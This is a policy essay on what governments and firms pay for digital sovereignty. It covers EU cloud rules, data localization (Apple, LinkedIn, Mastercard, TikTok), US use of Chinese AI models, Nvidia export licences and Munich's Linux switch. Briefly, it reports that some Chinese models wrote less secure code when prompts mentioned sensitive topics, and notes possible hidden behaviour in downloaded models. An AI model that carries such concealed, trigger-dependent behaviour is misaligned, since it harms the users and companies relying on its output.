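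Supporters of this approach tried and failed to extend it to the whole EU. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been working on a common certificate for cloud services since 2019, and some drafts included similar sovereignty rules. Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands traditionally resisted restrictive rules on cloud providers, although Whyman reports that they have become more favourable to them. The EU has still not adopted the certificate.

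Opponents had argued that the rules would be ruinously expensive. Whyman cites a European think tank's estimate that within two years they would cost €29–610 billion a year, depending on how widely they applied. The upper figure is almost nine times the European cloud market in 2022, so it must include very large losses in other industries. The range mostly shows that a rule's cost can depend more on how many buyers it covers than on how strict it is.

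The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June 2026, would instead leave technical security to the certificate and deal with sovereignty separately. It would create four "Union assurance levels", which differ from the SEAL scale, and require each government to decide which level each of its uses of the cloud needs. The proposal still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

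| Level | Estimated share of public-sector uses | Can American companies qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Generally yes |
| 2 | 20% | Yes, if they show that no foreign state can interfere |
| 3 | 9% | Very difficult because of the CLOUD Act |
| 4 | 1% | No |

The shares come from Agence Europe, which reports that the Commission based them on discussions with only three public authorities, but they help explain why critics disagree about the proposal. Peters (2026), writing for a technology industry association in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, objects that the proposal discriminates. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expects it to preserve the status quo. American companies would be largely shut out of the most sensitive tenth of public-sector uses, which might account for much more than a tenth of the spending,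 but they could compete for the rest.

Irion also warns that the levels could become maximum requirements, because an authority could not easily justify a stricter requirement for the 70% of uses at level 1. The proposal leaves hardware out of the assessment, and the Commission could later recognise providers from some non-EU countries at level 3.

The required level also affects the cost. The European Commission estimates that moving 60 systems would cost a mid-sized municipality €4.7–6.0 million over five years, but it assumes that 70% of those systems need only level 1. If the municipality could leave the level 1 systems with its American provider, and if they cost as much to move as the others on average, the total would fall to about €1.4–1.8 million.

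For the EU as a whole, Agence Europe compares costs to public authorities of €820 million to €4.4 billion with savings of €21–61 billion, but the two estimates are for different versions of the law. The costs are for a version in which governments could choose whether to assess their risks, while the savings are for a compulsory version that would cost authorities €4–18 billion. A large part of the savings would come from governments buying cloud services together, which they could do without requiring sovereignty, so those savings should not be subtracted from the price of control.

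Members of the European Parliament were pushing in November to reduce dependence on foreign providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The Cloud and AI Development Act was still a proposal when the Parliament's research service updated its briefing later that month (EPRS, *Cloud and AI development act*, 2026). The four levels will probably be one of the main points of conflict in the negotiations, according to *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech.

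### Telling control from a label

An outsider can learn a lot from who owns the provider and where its owners do business, because these facts determine which courts can give the provider orders. Ownership can change after a customer buys the service. Solvinity, a Dutch company, hosts part of the system that 16.5 million people use to identify themselves to the Dutch government, and the American company Kyndryl planned to buy Solvinity. A contract that lets the customer leave if the provider's owner changes protects the customer better than relying on the owner's nationality at signing.

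It is also fairly easy to establish who can decrypt the data, but harder to find out how long the service would last without its foreign supplier. The most convincing evidence would be a test in which the provider disconnected from that supplier and ran the service on its own for several months, fixing a security flaw during that time. A copy of the source code in Switzerland is of little use if no one in Europe has practised using it.

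By these standards, American clouds with local storage and added controls give some protection, mainly against careless or unauthorised access, but they do not remove the risks that make buyers want sovereignty. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud should be better able to keep running if it is cut off from the rest of AWS, because it has its own staff and a local copy of the code, but an American company still owns it. S3NS and Bleu do more to block American legal orders but would still lose their updates in a serious dispute. Scaleway and STACKIT develop their own technology and come closest to full control, although they too need foreign chips.

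The European Commission's own purchase shows that a label can overstate what a service provides. The Commission chose four groups of providers in April 2026, and its *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) describes those at SEAL-3 as immune from supply chain disruption by non-EU parties. But the Commission defines SEAL-3 as allowing "marginal control" from outside the EU, and it acknowledges the dependence on foreign chips. It also says that checking bidders' self-declarations took considerable effort, which is a reason to prefer independent audits.

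We might expect buyers to choose the cheapest version that satisfies the rule. The French case fits, at least on the sellers' side. The rule specified ownership, and Google and Microsoft found French owners while continuing to supply the software. If the EU adopts the proposed levels, most level 1 uses will probably stay with American companies. The Commission seems to expect something similar, since it forecasts a 17% market share at best.

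The Commission's purchase is evidence against this. It required only SEAL-2, but three of the four winners reached SEAL-3, while the group using S3NS stayed at the minimum. The Commission compared eligible bids partly by a separate sovereignty score, so providers had a reason to exceed the minimum. It also wanted to set an example, and €30 million a year is a small amount to spend on that.

Some other buyers have also gone further, though no general EU rule required it. Finland postponed moving its election management system to AWS, and the French government is replacing American video-conferencing software with an open-source system. In both cases, the government that feared the dependence also decided what to buy. A municipality that must follow someone else's rule has less reason to pay for more than the minimum.

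This limits what we can infer from the price of a sovereign cloud. A buyer that chooses a service because it believes the service will protect it values control at least as much as the premium it pays. But if a buyer picks the cheapest service with the right certificate, the premium measures only what it would pay to comply, and it might have paid the same for a certificate that gave it no control. Superficial compliance with AI safety rules would raise the same problem, because what a developer spends to pass an evaluation need not reflect how much it values a safe system.

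## Reading how firms respond: data localization laws

A foreign company that moves its customers' data into a country because the law there requires it is obeying a rule it didn't write, as is a municipality that buys the cheapest certified cloud. The company can comply, lose the market, or delay until the government punishes it.

*The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023) counts 96 such measures in 40 countries by early 2023, about half of them introduced since 2015. Governments say they want to protect privacy, give regulators access to records, keep sensitive data from foreign powers or help domestic industry, though these aren't always their real reasons.

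### Three kinds of rule

| What the law requires | Example | Main cost to a foreign firm |
|---|---|---|
| A copy kept in the country | Sweden, for accounting records | Duplicate storage and security |
| Storage only in the country | India, for payment data | Lost scale and a split dataset, as well as local facilities |
| Approval before data leave | China, for "important data" and large sets of personal data | Paperwork, waiting and the risk of refusal, as well as local storage |

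The first kind is usually the cheapest, because the firm can keep processing everything at its main data centre. Server space costs little, but payment companies told Del Giovane and colleagues that every copy needs the same protection as the original, which takes more equipment and staff.

A firm that has to keep the only copy of a country's data in that country also loses the savings from running a few large data centres. It has to split its dataset, which matters most for work that improves with more data. A card network looks for fraud by comparing payments from around the world, and it will miss some patterns if it can't combine one country's payments with the rest. The Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, estimates that local storage combined with a ban on sharing could cause a 50% loss in fraud modelling.

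Approval rules add uncertainty. Under China's 2022 rules, a company needed a security assessment before sending personal data abroad if it handled the data of a million people, or if it had sent abroad the data of 100,000 people in the preceding year (10,000 if the data were sensitive). The national regulator had 45 days to decide, and its approval lasted two years. Companies also needed approval to export "important data", but the definition was so broad that a firm might not know whether it held any.

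### Apple, LinkedIn and Mastercard

Apple complied with China's law on local data storage. In 2017 it said it would open a data centre in China, both to obey the law and to speed up iCloud, its online storage service (Fortune, 2021). It was due to hand the Chinese service to a local operator, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, by 28 February 2018, according to *How Apple is Paving the Way to a 'Cloud Dictatorship' in China* (Lo, 2018). In July 2018 the operator moved the data to servers belonging to China Telecom, a state-owned company. MacRumors (2018) put the cost of Apple's new data centre at $1 billion and described it as already open. But in May 2021 Apple still hoped to finish its centre in Guiyang the following month, so the data probably moved well before the building was ready.

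Besides money, Apple gave up some control over its Chinese customers' data. *A Hard Bargain for Apple in China*, a New York Times investigation by Nicas, Zhong and Wakabayashi (2021), reports that Chinese state employees ran the computers that stored the data. Apple had dropped the encryption technology it used elsewhere because China would not allow it, and it kept the keys in the same data centres as the data. Another Fortune (2021) article reports that Apple had also changed its user agreement to make the local operator the legal owner of Chinese customers' iCloud data. Apple said the data were safe. It sells its products worldwide partly on their privacy, so these terms could hurt its business outside China too.

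LinkedIn lost its Russian market after the country's law on storing citizens' personal data took effect in September 2015. Elterman's *Why LinkedIn was banned in Russia* reports that a Moscow court ruled against the company on 4 August 2016, a higher court upheld the ruling on 10 November, and the regulator ordered telecom companies to block the site a week later. The regulator said that Google, Uber, eBay and Booking.com had taken steps to move their data, according to IBTimes' *Russia to block access to LinkedIn following court ruling on user data*.

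Russia was a small market for LinkedIn. The company had just over 6 million registered users there (Tsvetkova and Osborn, 2016, *Russia starts blocking LinkedIn website after court ruling*), out of about 467 million worldwide. Microsoft was then buying LinkedIn for $26.2 billion, or $56 a member. At that price the Russian members would be worth about $340 million, which is probably too high because LinkedIn earned most of its money in richer countries.

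LinkedIn had not complied by the time of the block, but we can't call this a clear refusal. It was still asking the regulator for a meeting after the first ruling, and it might have accepted some version of the rule. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* (2016) reports that many observers thought Russia had singled out LinkedIn to gain leverage over other companies.

Mastercard was slow to comply when India's central bank ordered payment companies, on 6 April 2018, to store data on domestic payments only in India. The bank wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to the data, The Wire (2022) reports. On 14 July 2021 it found that Mastercard still had not complied and barred the company from taking new Indian customers from 22 July. It lifted the bar on 16 June 2022, citing "satisfactory compliance", according to the Reserve Bank of India (2022). Existing customers could keep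 using their cards, but losing almost 11 months of new customers was a serious penalty because India was one of Mastercard's main growth markets. The bank had imposed the same penalty on Diners Club from May 2021 and also lifted it once the company complied.

### The firm's calculation

The three responses differ, but the same calculation can produce all of them. A firm complies when

profit from the market > cost of compliance + cost of the concession elsewhere.

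Suppose Alder sells its AI models in a foreign country and would lose $50 million a year in profit by leaving. The country orders it to keep all local customers' data inside the border. A second data centre and its staff cost Alder $15 million a year, and splitting its dataset costs another $5 million. Some customers in other countries distrust that country's government and leave, which costs $10 million. Complying costs $30 million in total, $20 million less than leaving, so Alder complies.

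If the profit were only $25 million, Alder would leave. But it would stay if its other customers didn't mind the concession, because complying would then cost $20 million. The concession can therefore make a firm leave even when the profit would cover the servers. A second government may also see Alder give way and make the same demand, so Alder should count the cost of meeting that demand when it decides on the first.

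Alder can offset part of its costs by raising local prices or offering fewer local services. Del Giovane and colleagues report that payment companies do both in large markets, but may leave small ones or stop investing in them. In large markets, local customers therefore bear part of the cost of their own government's rule.

Delay can also save a firm money. Suppose the regulator has a 20% chance each year of barring Alder from taking new customers, and a year-long bar would cost Alder $40 million. Waiting saves $30 million a year and has an expected cost of $8 million, so Alder waits. Once the regulator acts, each further year of waiting is certain to cost $40 million, more than it saves, so Alder complies. Mastercard's conduct fits this pattern, although technical difficulty or a dispute over what the rule required could also explain it.

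Alder's opinion of the rule has hardly mattered so far. If it thought local storage was worth $2 million a year for its own sake, its decision would change only if the profit from the market were between $28 million and $30 million. Seeing Alder comply at a profit of $50 million therefore doesn't show whether it values local storage for its own sake.

### TikTok's offers to two governments

TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, spent heavily on local storage before it knew whether the spending would save its American business. US officials feared that China's government could obtain Americans' data or manipulate what they saw. In response, TikTok proposed Project Texas, which would store American users' data on servers run by the US company Oracle and put it under a separate unit with 1,500 employees. Fortune (2023) put the plan's cost at $1.5 billion. In May 2024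 TikTok told the U.S. Court of Appeals (2024) that it had voluntarily invested more than $2 billion.

The offer failed. The two sides had negotiated a draft agreement of about 90 pages that would have let the government shut the app down if TikTok broke certain promises. But officials concluded that some American data could still reach China and that ByteDance's executives could still direct the American business. The agreement also depended on trusting ByteDance, which officials did not. In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring a sale. The court upheld it that December and declined to override the judgement of the risk that the government had reached after more than two years of talks, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

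The sale closed in January 2026, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9% of the new American company and still owns the recommendation algorithm, which it licenses to the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that the deal valued the American business at about $14 billion. If a ban would have destroyed a business worth that much, spending $2 billion made sense if it raised the chance of keeping the business by at least 14 percentage points. ByteDance probably valued the business at more than its forced-sale price, so a smaller increase might have been enough.

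TikTok's announced spending on Project Clover, its European plan, is much larger. In November 2023, the company said it would spend more than €12 billion over ten years (Bertram 2023, *TikTok sets new standards for security and sustainability through €12bn Project Clover*). That is about €1.2 billion a year, which matches the figure for its European data centres in a letter from TikTok to the Danish parliament. It is nearly €7 a year for each of the 175 million European users that TikTok (2025) reports. The plan includes data centres in Norway and Finland, and TikTok has hired the British security firm NCC Group to monitor access to the data. While it was building the centres, TikTok kept Europeans' data in a separate "enclave" on servers in the United States.

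The €12 billion is a gross figure, which TikTok has promised to spend over ten years. Only the extra cost of using European sites, separating the data and paying outside monitors counts towards the price of staying in the European market. TikTok has kept building, though, and in April 2026 it announced a second data centre in Finland, costing €1 billion (The Next Web, *TikTok is spending €1B on a second Finnish data centre*, 2026). A former Finnish minister called for the project to be reconsidered, so the investment has not settled the political question.

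### What localization costs the economy

The most widely cited cost figures come from a 2022 survey by the OECD and the World Trade Organization (WTO), with full answers from 85 businesses in 32 countries. On average, firms expected their data management costs to rise by 16% under a rule requiring a local copy, and by 55% if the rule also banned transfers.

The second figure is fragile because about 40 of its 55 percentage points come from one assumption. About 8% of the firms said that a ban on transfers would stop them operating internationally, and Del Giovane and colleagues counted each of those as a cost increase of 500%. Around 30% of the firms said they did not know what the cost would be. The rest gave the costs they expected, and they had an interest in discouraging such rules.

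Data management is also a small part of most firms' spending. OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) calculates from the survey that local storage would raise a firm's total costs by between 0.016% in the food industry and 0.387% in machinery and transport equipment. Even the higher figure gives a k of 1.004 for the whole business. k would be much higher for a cloud or payments company, whose main work is handling data.

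OECD/WTO then used a model of world trade to simulate what would happen if every country adopted the same policy.

| Policy in every country | World GDP | World exports |
|---|---|---|
| No localization rules | +0.18% | +0.26% |
| A local copy, with transfers allowed | +0.04% | +0.19% |
| Local storage and no transfers, in finance, telecoms and IT services | −0.56% | −0.95% |
| Local storage and no transfers, in all sectors | −4.63% | −8.49% |

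The second policy slightly raises GDP because it would replace stricter rules in some countries, although the publication's summary reports a small fall instead. Nearly all of the loss in the last row comes from restricting data flows. In a separate simulation, restricting them everywhere without adding new storage rules reduced GDP by 4.53%, so local storage accounts for only about 0.1 percentage points of the loss.

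These figures are modelled estimates for scenarios that OECD/WTO describes as hypothetical. The model takes its storage costs from the survey of 85 firms and its trade costs from a statistical estimate of how digital restrictions affect exports. The sponsors' interests also matter in judging this research. Both organisations exist partly to promote trade, and Japan, which has long campaigned for freer data flows, paid for Del Giovane and colleagues' work. In India, an internet industry association sponsored ICRIER's *Economic Implications of Cross Border Data Flows*, which also reports what firms expected localization to cost.

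Measured effects are scarcer. OECD/WTO cites Sun and Trefler, who found that adopting AI increased an app's foreign users tenfold, but that strong restrictions on data flows in the users' country halved the effect. This is evidence of what firms lose when data cannot move freely, but it doesn't measure the cost of a law that only requires a local copy.

There are more studies of privacy law, but most of the costs they find don't depend on where data is stored. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness*, a 2023 review of research on the EU's data protection law, includes a finding that privacy rules made banner advertisements 65% less effective at changing people's stated intention to buy. An advertiser would bear that loss even if all its data stayed in Europe. Only 14% of the localization rules that Del Giovane and colleagues counted apply specifically to personal data,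 so adding the costs of privacy law would greatly inflate the estimate.

### Why some governments retreated

Several governments mainly wanted to be able to inspect firms' records, and they relaxed their localization rules after finding a cheaper way to do so. A firm can usually guarantee access to its records without a local server. Until 2015, Denmark required firms to keep their accounts in the country. It then let them store records abroad if the authorities could still obtain them. Brazil took a similar approach to financial data in 2021. Chile kept its requirement for a backup data centre but began to allow exemptions in 2019.

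China's retreat had more to do with the economy. In March 2024 the government exempted many routine transfers, such as those needed to book travel or manage staff. It also raised the threshold for a security assessment of non-sensitive personal data from 100,000 people to a million. Foreign investment had fallen sharply the year before, and foreign companies had complained that vague rules were holding up ordinary business. The government kept its controls on important data, so it gave up the part of the policy that cost it investment and probably did least for security.

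India narrowed its plans before they became law. A 2018 draft would have made companies keep a copy of all personal data in the country and store "critical" data only there. Technology companies, the US government and Indian start-ups that relied on foreign services objected. The law that Parliament passed in 2023 lets companies send personal data abroad, except to countries the government restricts. But it left the central bank's payments rule in force, and rules issued in 2025 allow the government to make some large companies keep specified data in India. Indian officials seem to have decided that localizing all personal data would cost too much, but they were still willing to require it for data they considered important.

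### What compliance reveals

When a firm complies with a data localization law, the cost of complying is a minimum estimate of what the market is worth to it. Apple's concessions show that staying in China was worth at least what they cost, and probably much more, since Apple also assembled most of its products there. The concessions don't show that Apple shared the Chinese government's wish for control over the data. In countries that left it free to choose, Apple used the stronger encryption that China had rejected.

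Spending beyond what the law requires would be better evidence that a firm values the goal itself. TikTok's spending on Project Clover was voluntary, but fear of losing another market explains it well enough. TikTok already faced a possible ban in the United States and was trying to reassure European regulators.

A government's power over a foreign firm depends heavily on how much profit it can take away. China could demand encryption keys from Apple, but LinkedIn's 6 million users in Russia were not enough to make it comply in time. Governments might similarly use access to their markets to make AI developers pay a safety tax.

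## Comparing costs paid with costs refused

LinkedIn lost its Russian users, but most of the states and firms described so far eventually paid for control. Their cases are easy to find because people wrote about the sacrifices they made, so they cannot show how often states and firms make sacrifices, or why.

Political scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. Suppose the domestic cloud offers its service at a 10% premium to twelve companies, including Alder. Four accept and eight refuse, but only the acceptances make the news. An analyst who relies on news reports would conclude that every company offered the service paid the premium, when only a third did.

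The analyst may also misjudge the companies' reasons. Suppose the government had offered a subsidy to three of the four companies that accepted. The subsidy would then seem to matter a great deal, but the eight refusals could follow either of two patterns.

| | Paid | Refused | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1, subsidy offered | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| Pattern 1, no subsidy | 1 | 2 | 33% |
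| Pattern 2, subsidy offered | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Pattern 2, no subsidy | 1 | 8 | 11% |

The subsidy makes no difference in the first pattern but is nearly decisive in the second. Both patterns include the same four acceptances, so the analyst can distinguish them only by looking at the refusals.

Adding refusals to the sample still does not show how often states and firms pay. If an analyst collects four acceptances and four refusals, the payment rate in the sample is half only because the analyst chose those numbers. Medical researchers face the same limit when they compare people who have a rare disease with people who don't. They can learn what makes the disease more likely, but not how common it is.

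Many refusals also leave no record. For instance, the EU governments that had not used their powers against risky telecom suppliers by 2023 had no decision to announce. The three refusals below are well documented, so they are probably more dramatic than most.

### American companies adopt cheap Chinese AI models

In June 2026 Lindy, a San Francisco start-up that sells AI assistants for email and calendars, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's V4. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that Lindy's founder, Flo Crivello, said the company had spent more on Anthropic than on payroll for its more than two dozen employees, and that DeepSeek was ten times cheaper. Staying with Anthropic would therefore have meant a k of about 10.

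V4 is an open-weight model, which means that DeepSeek publishes its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and anyone can download it and run it on their own servers. The Republican chairs of two House committees investigated how widely American companies use Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they found that both start-ups and large corporations are adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

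Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, describes how the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The delivery company DoorDash has spent at least $5,000 running each of 25 families of Chinese models.

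These companies had access to several official warnings. In 2025 a Commerce Department centre warned of possible security risks in foreign AI systems, according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). Three American security agencies issued a joint advisory in September 2026. The House investigation also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front.

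The companies have a better defence than this suggests. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, says that no Chinese company receives his company's data and that lawmakers misunderstand how open models work (Lung, *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*). The two committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer later changes the terms for newer versions.

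A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers may even gain control over its data, because it no longer sends them to an outside supplier. Yasir Atalan of CSIS gives this as one reason for the models' appeal in *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026). But the company cannot easily rule out a flaw or hidden behaviour in the model itself.

Lindy's refusal therefore gives only a loose upper limit on what it would pay for control. As with Alder, a company may care a good deal about security and still refuse the more expensive option because it doubts that option would protect it much better.

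Companies that do pay for American models often want something other than control. Comment.io, a new software company, keeps using them because its founder expects that fixing a cheaper model's mistakes would take two or three more weeks. DoorDash's code-review system sends simple work to Moonshot's Kimi and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection into a Governance Test*. DoorDash says this combination cost less and performed better than its earlier system, which used only American models.

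No law makes private companies pay the premium. Some government departments have banned Chinese models, according to Slashdot. A general ban might violate the First Amendment's protection of speech, according to an analyst in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. A company that gave up Chinese models on its own would have to compete with rivals that kept them.

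### Washington lets Nvidia sell better chips to China

The US government seeks to control AI chips by keeping the best ones away from China. The main costs are American companies' lost sales and whatever China does in response. When the government stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company wrote off about $4.5 billion, mainly for chips it could no longer sell.

Washington changed course within three months, agreeing in July to license sales of the H20 to China again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and which come mostly from China. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chips sold to China under these licences. In December, after further trade talks, Washington extended the permission to the H200 and raised its share to 25%.

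The written terms for the H200 came in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, replaced a presumption that it would deny applications with a case-by-case review. The seller has to show that:

- exports to China will not delay any American customer's order;
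- total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users;
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample of the chips before export.

The test also helps the government collect its money. Nvidia's chips are made abroad, so they have to enter the United States for testing, where they presumably become subject to a new 25% tariff, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the government uses this roundabout method because American law forbids it to charge for export licences.

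The administration argues that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", in the words of Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's chips also keep using its software, which leaves Huawei with fewer customers. The Chinese government seems to find this argument plausible, since it turned H200s away partly to protect its own chip industry.

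Critics reply that China is short of computing power and that the sales would relieve the shortage. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, published by a data-centre services company, estimates that the rule allows up to 900,000 H200-class chips, twice China's domestic production capacity for 2026. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of Huawei's output would make the allowed sales about equal to domestic production, which is still a very large addition. According to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, members of Congress demanded information and advanced a bill to write the ban on Blackwell chips into law.

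The government's revenue alone cannot explain the decision well. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips to China in its best-documented quarter, and the government's 25% share of that would be $600 million. China's power to withhold magnets from American factories was probably worth far more. Washington's refusal was also partial, because it still bars Blackwell chips but allows weaker products. AsiaOne reports that three Chinese companies recently ordered more than 3 million units of one such product, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

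### Munich moves to Linux and back

In May 2003, Munich's city council voted to move about 14,000 office computers from Microsoft Windows to Linux, a free operating system that no single company controls. Microsoft was about to end support for the city's old version of Windows. The council wanted to stop depending on one supplier's timetable and prices, and was not guarding against a hostile state.

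Microsoft's chief executive flew in to lobby the mayor, and the company cut its bid from about $37 million to $24 million, according to a USA Today report that year. The council still chose a Linux plan priced at about $36 million. That made k 1.5 relative to Microsoft's last offer, and the city paid the difference from its own budget. Some councillors may also have expected savings on later licences or more work for local software firms, so the city may not have paid the whole premium for independence.

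The move took about ten years, and the city and Microsoft never agreed on what it cost. In 2012 the city reported spending €23 million, against €34 million for a comparable Microsoft system, which gives a k of about 0.7. A study that Microsoft commissioned from Hewlett-Packard put Linux at €61 million and Windows at €17 million, a k of 3.6. Each side chose its own assumptions about staff, training and upgrades, and the true ratio could lie almost anywhere between 0.7 and 3.6.

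By the end of 2013 nearly 15,000 of the city's computers ran Linux, although many machines kept Windows for specialist programs that needed it. A new mayor, Dieter Reiter, took office in 2014 and openly criticised the system. Employees complained about crashes and about documents losing their formatting when exchanged with outsiders. In 2016 consultants from Accenture, a Microsoft partner, traced many of the problems to the way the city organised its computer departments, which changing the operating system would not fix.

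The council nevertheless decided in 2017 to return to Windows and approved about €50 million for the change, more than it had originally planned to spend on becoming independent. It was therefore not trying to save money in the short run, and apparently no longer wanted to put up with the incompatibility and complaints. Supporters of Linux pointed out that Microsoft had recently moved its German headquarters to Munich, but city leaders denied any connection. In 2020 a new governing coalition agreed to prefer open-source software where practical, but it did not reverse the return to Windows.

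### Scoring the cases

Seven conditions might explain why some actors accepted costs and others refused them. Each condition scores 1 if it clearly held at the time of the decision, ½ if it held partly and 0 if it did not. A dash means the condition does not apply, and a question mark means a reasonable person could choose a different score.

- **Adversary:** officials had named a hostile state or a supplier they feared. A supplier without a hostile state behind it scores ½.
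- **Substitute:** the payer could do its main work without the foreign product, ignoring price.
- **Compensation:** someone else covered most of the payer's extra cost. A small contribution scores ½.
- **Other pays:** the body that made the decision bore little of the cost.
- **Rivals bound:** the payer's main competitors faced the same rule.
- **Exemptions:** the rule gave way where the cost was highest. Extra time alone scores ½.
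- **Checkable:** an outsider could confirm compliance without much effort.

| Case | Outcome | Adversary | Substitute | Compensation | Other pays | Rivals bound | Exemptions | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US removal of Huawei, after full funding | Paid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0? | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| British removal of Huawei | Paid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Apple's data storage in China | Paid | ½? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
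| European Commission's own cloud | Paid | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1? | ½ |
| Munich in 2003 | Paid | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| China's limits on Nvidia chips | Partly paid | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½? |
| EU draft law on telecom suppliers | Partly paid | ½? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| India's data storage rules | Partly paid | 0? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½? |
| Munich in 2017 | Refused | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
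| American firms using Chinese models | Refused | 1 | ½? | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| US controls on H20 and H200 sales | Refused | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½? | ½ |
| Most European cloud buyers | Refused | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | ½ |
| *Average of paid cases* | | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| *Average of refused cases* | | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The paid cases differ most from the refusals in whether a rule also covered rivals. One did in all three paid cases with competitors. Among the refusals, the highest score on this factor is Nvidia's ½, because its rival AMD faces the same export controls but Huawei does not. Usable substitutes and compliance that outsiders can check were also more common among the paid cases. A named adversary was about equally common in both groups. American officials have named China as a threat for years, yet neither Lindy nor the administration,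 in its chip policy, gave up everything this warning might seem to require.

Some of these differences depend on doubtful scores. American companies could replace Chinese models with closed American ones that perform better, which might justify a substitute score of 1 and would cut the gap between paid and refused cases from 0.4 to about 0.23. But a company that wants a model it can download has no equal replacement, because the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in a ranking that the House investigation used. Anyone who scores these cases also knows how they ended, and could easily resolve doubts in favour of the expected pattern.

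The table leaves out price, which may explain much of the result. Munich accepted a k of about 1.5 and China imposed a k of 1.2 to 1.5 on inference, but Lindy faced a k of 10. At a k of 1.2, Lindy might have stayed with an American model without any rule, subsidy or inspection.

### Changes within a case

A case in which the decision changed over time gives stronger evidence than a comparison between unlike cases, such as a German city and an American phone company. Within one case, the country, the technology and the threat usually stay much the same, which leaves fewer explanations for the change.

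The removal of Huawei equipment in the United States is the clearest example. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but carriers kept buying it (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). There was already an adversary, and Western substitutes were available. Carriers began removing the equipment only after Congress required it and promised money, and half said they could not finish until Congress covered the full cost. This supports both a binding rule and compensation, at least for firms that cannot afford to comply. Because Congress introduced the two together, the case doesn't show whether either would have worked alone.

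Chinese AI models have so far followed the first part of that history. The House committees opened their investigation in April 2026, yet DeepSeek's share of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from around 9% in January to nearly 20% in July, according to NPR. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so the figures may exaggerate the trend in the wider economy. Even so, warnings without a rule seem to do little when the price difference is large.

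Cursor may become an exception. It told the committees that it plans to explore dropping Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", though it has set no timetable. Political pressure is only one possible cause. SpaceX bought Cursor in August, and *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two companies now work together on SpaceX's Grok models. Cursor therefore has a substitute and an owner with a reason to prefer it. OpenAI has announced that it plans to stop supplying Cursor from 12 November (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026), which shows that an American supplier can cut a customer off too.

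Exemptions look more important in individual cases than in the table. China allowed some H200s for training when the shortage became severe, and India dropped general data localization while keeping its payments rule. Both governments gave up the most expensive part of a policy and kept the rest. An average hides this because an exemption can be either a sign that a government is retreating or the reason it doesn't have to retreat further.

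Washington's reversal and the EU's softening of its telecom law suggest that willingness to pay also depends on whether the adversary can retaliate, a condition missing from the table. China could punish the United States by withholding magnets, and European governments feared that it would retaliate against their exporters. Washington and the EU still treated China as an adversary but reduced their demands. A measure that companies could afford on its own may therefore cost too much once retaliation is included.

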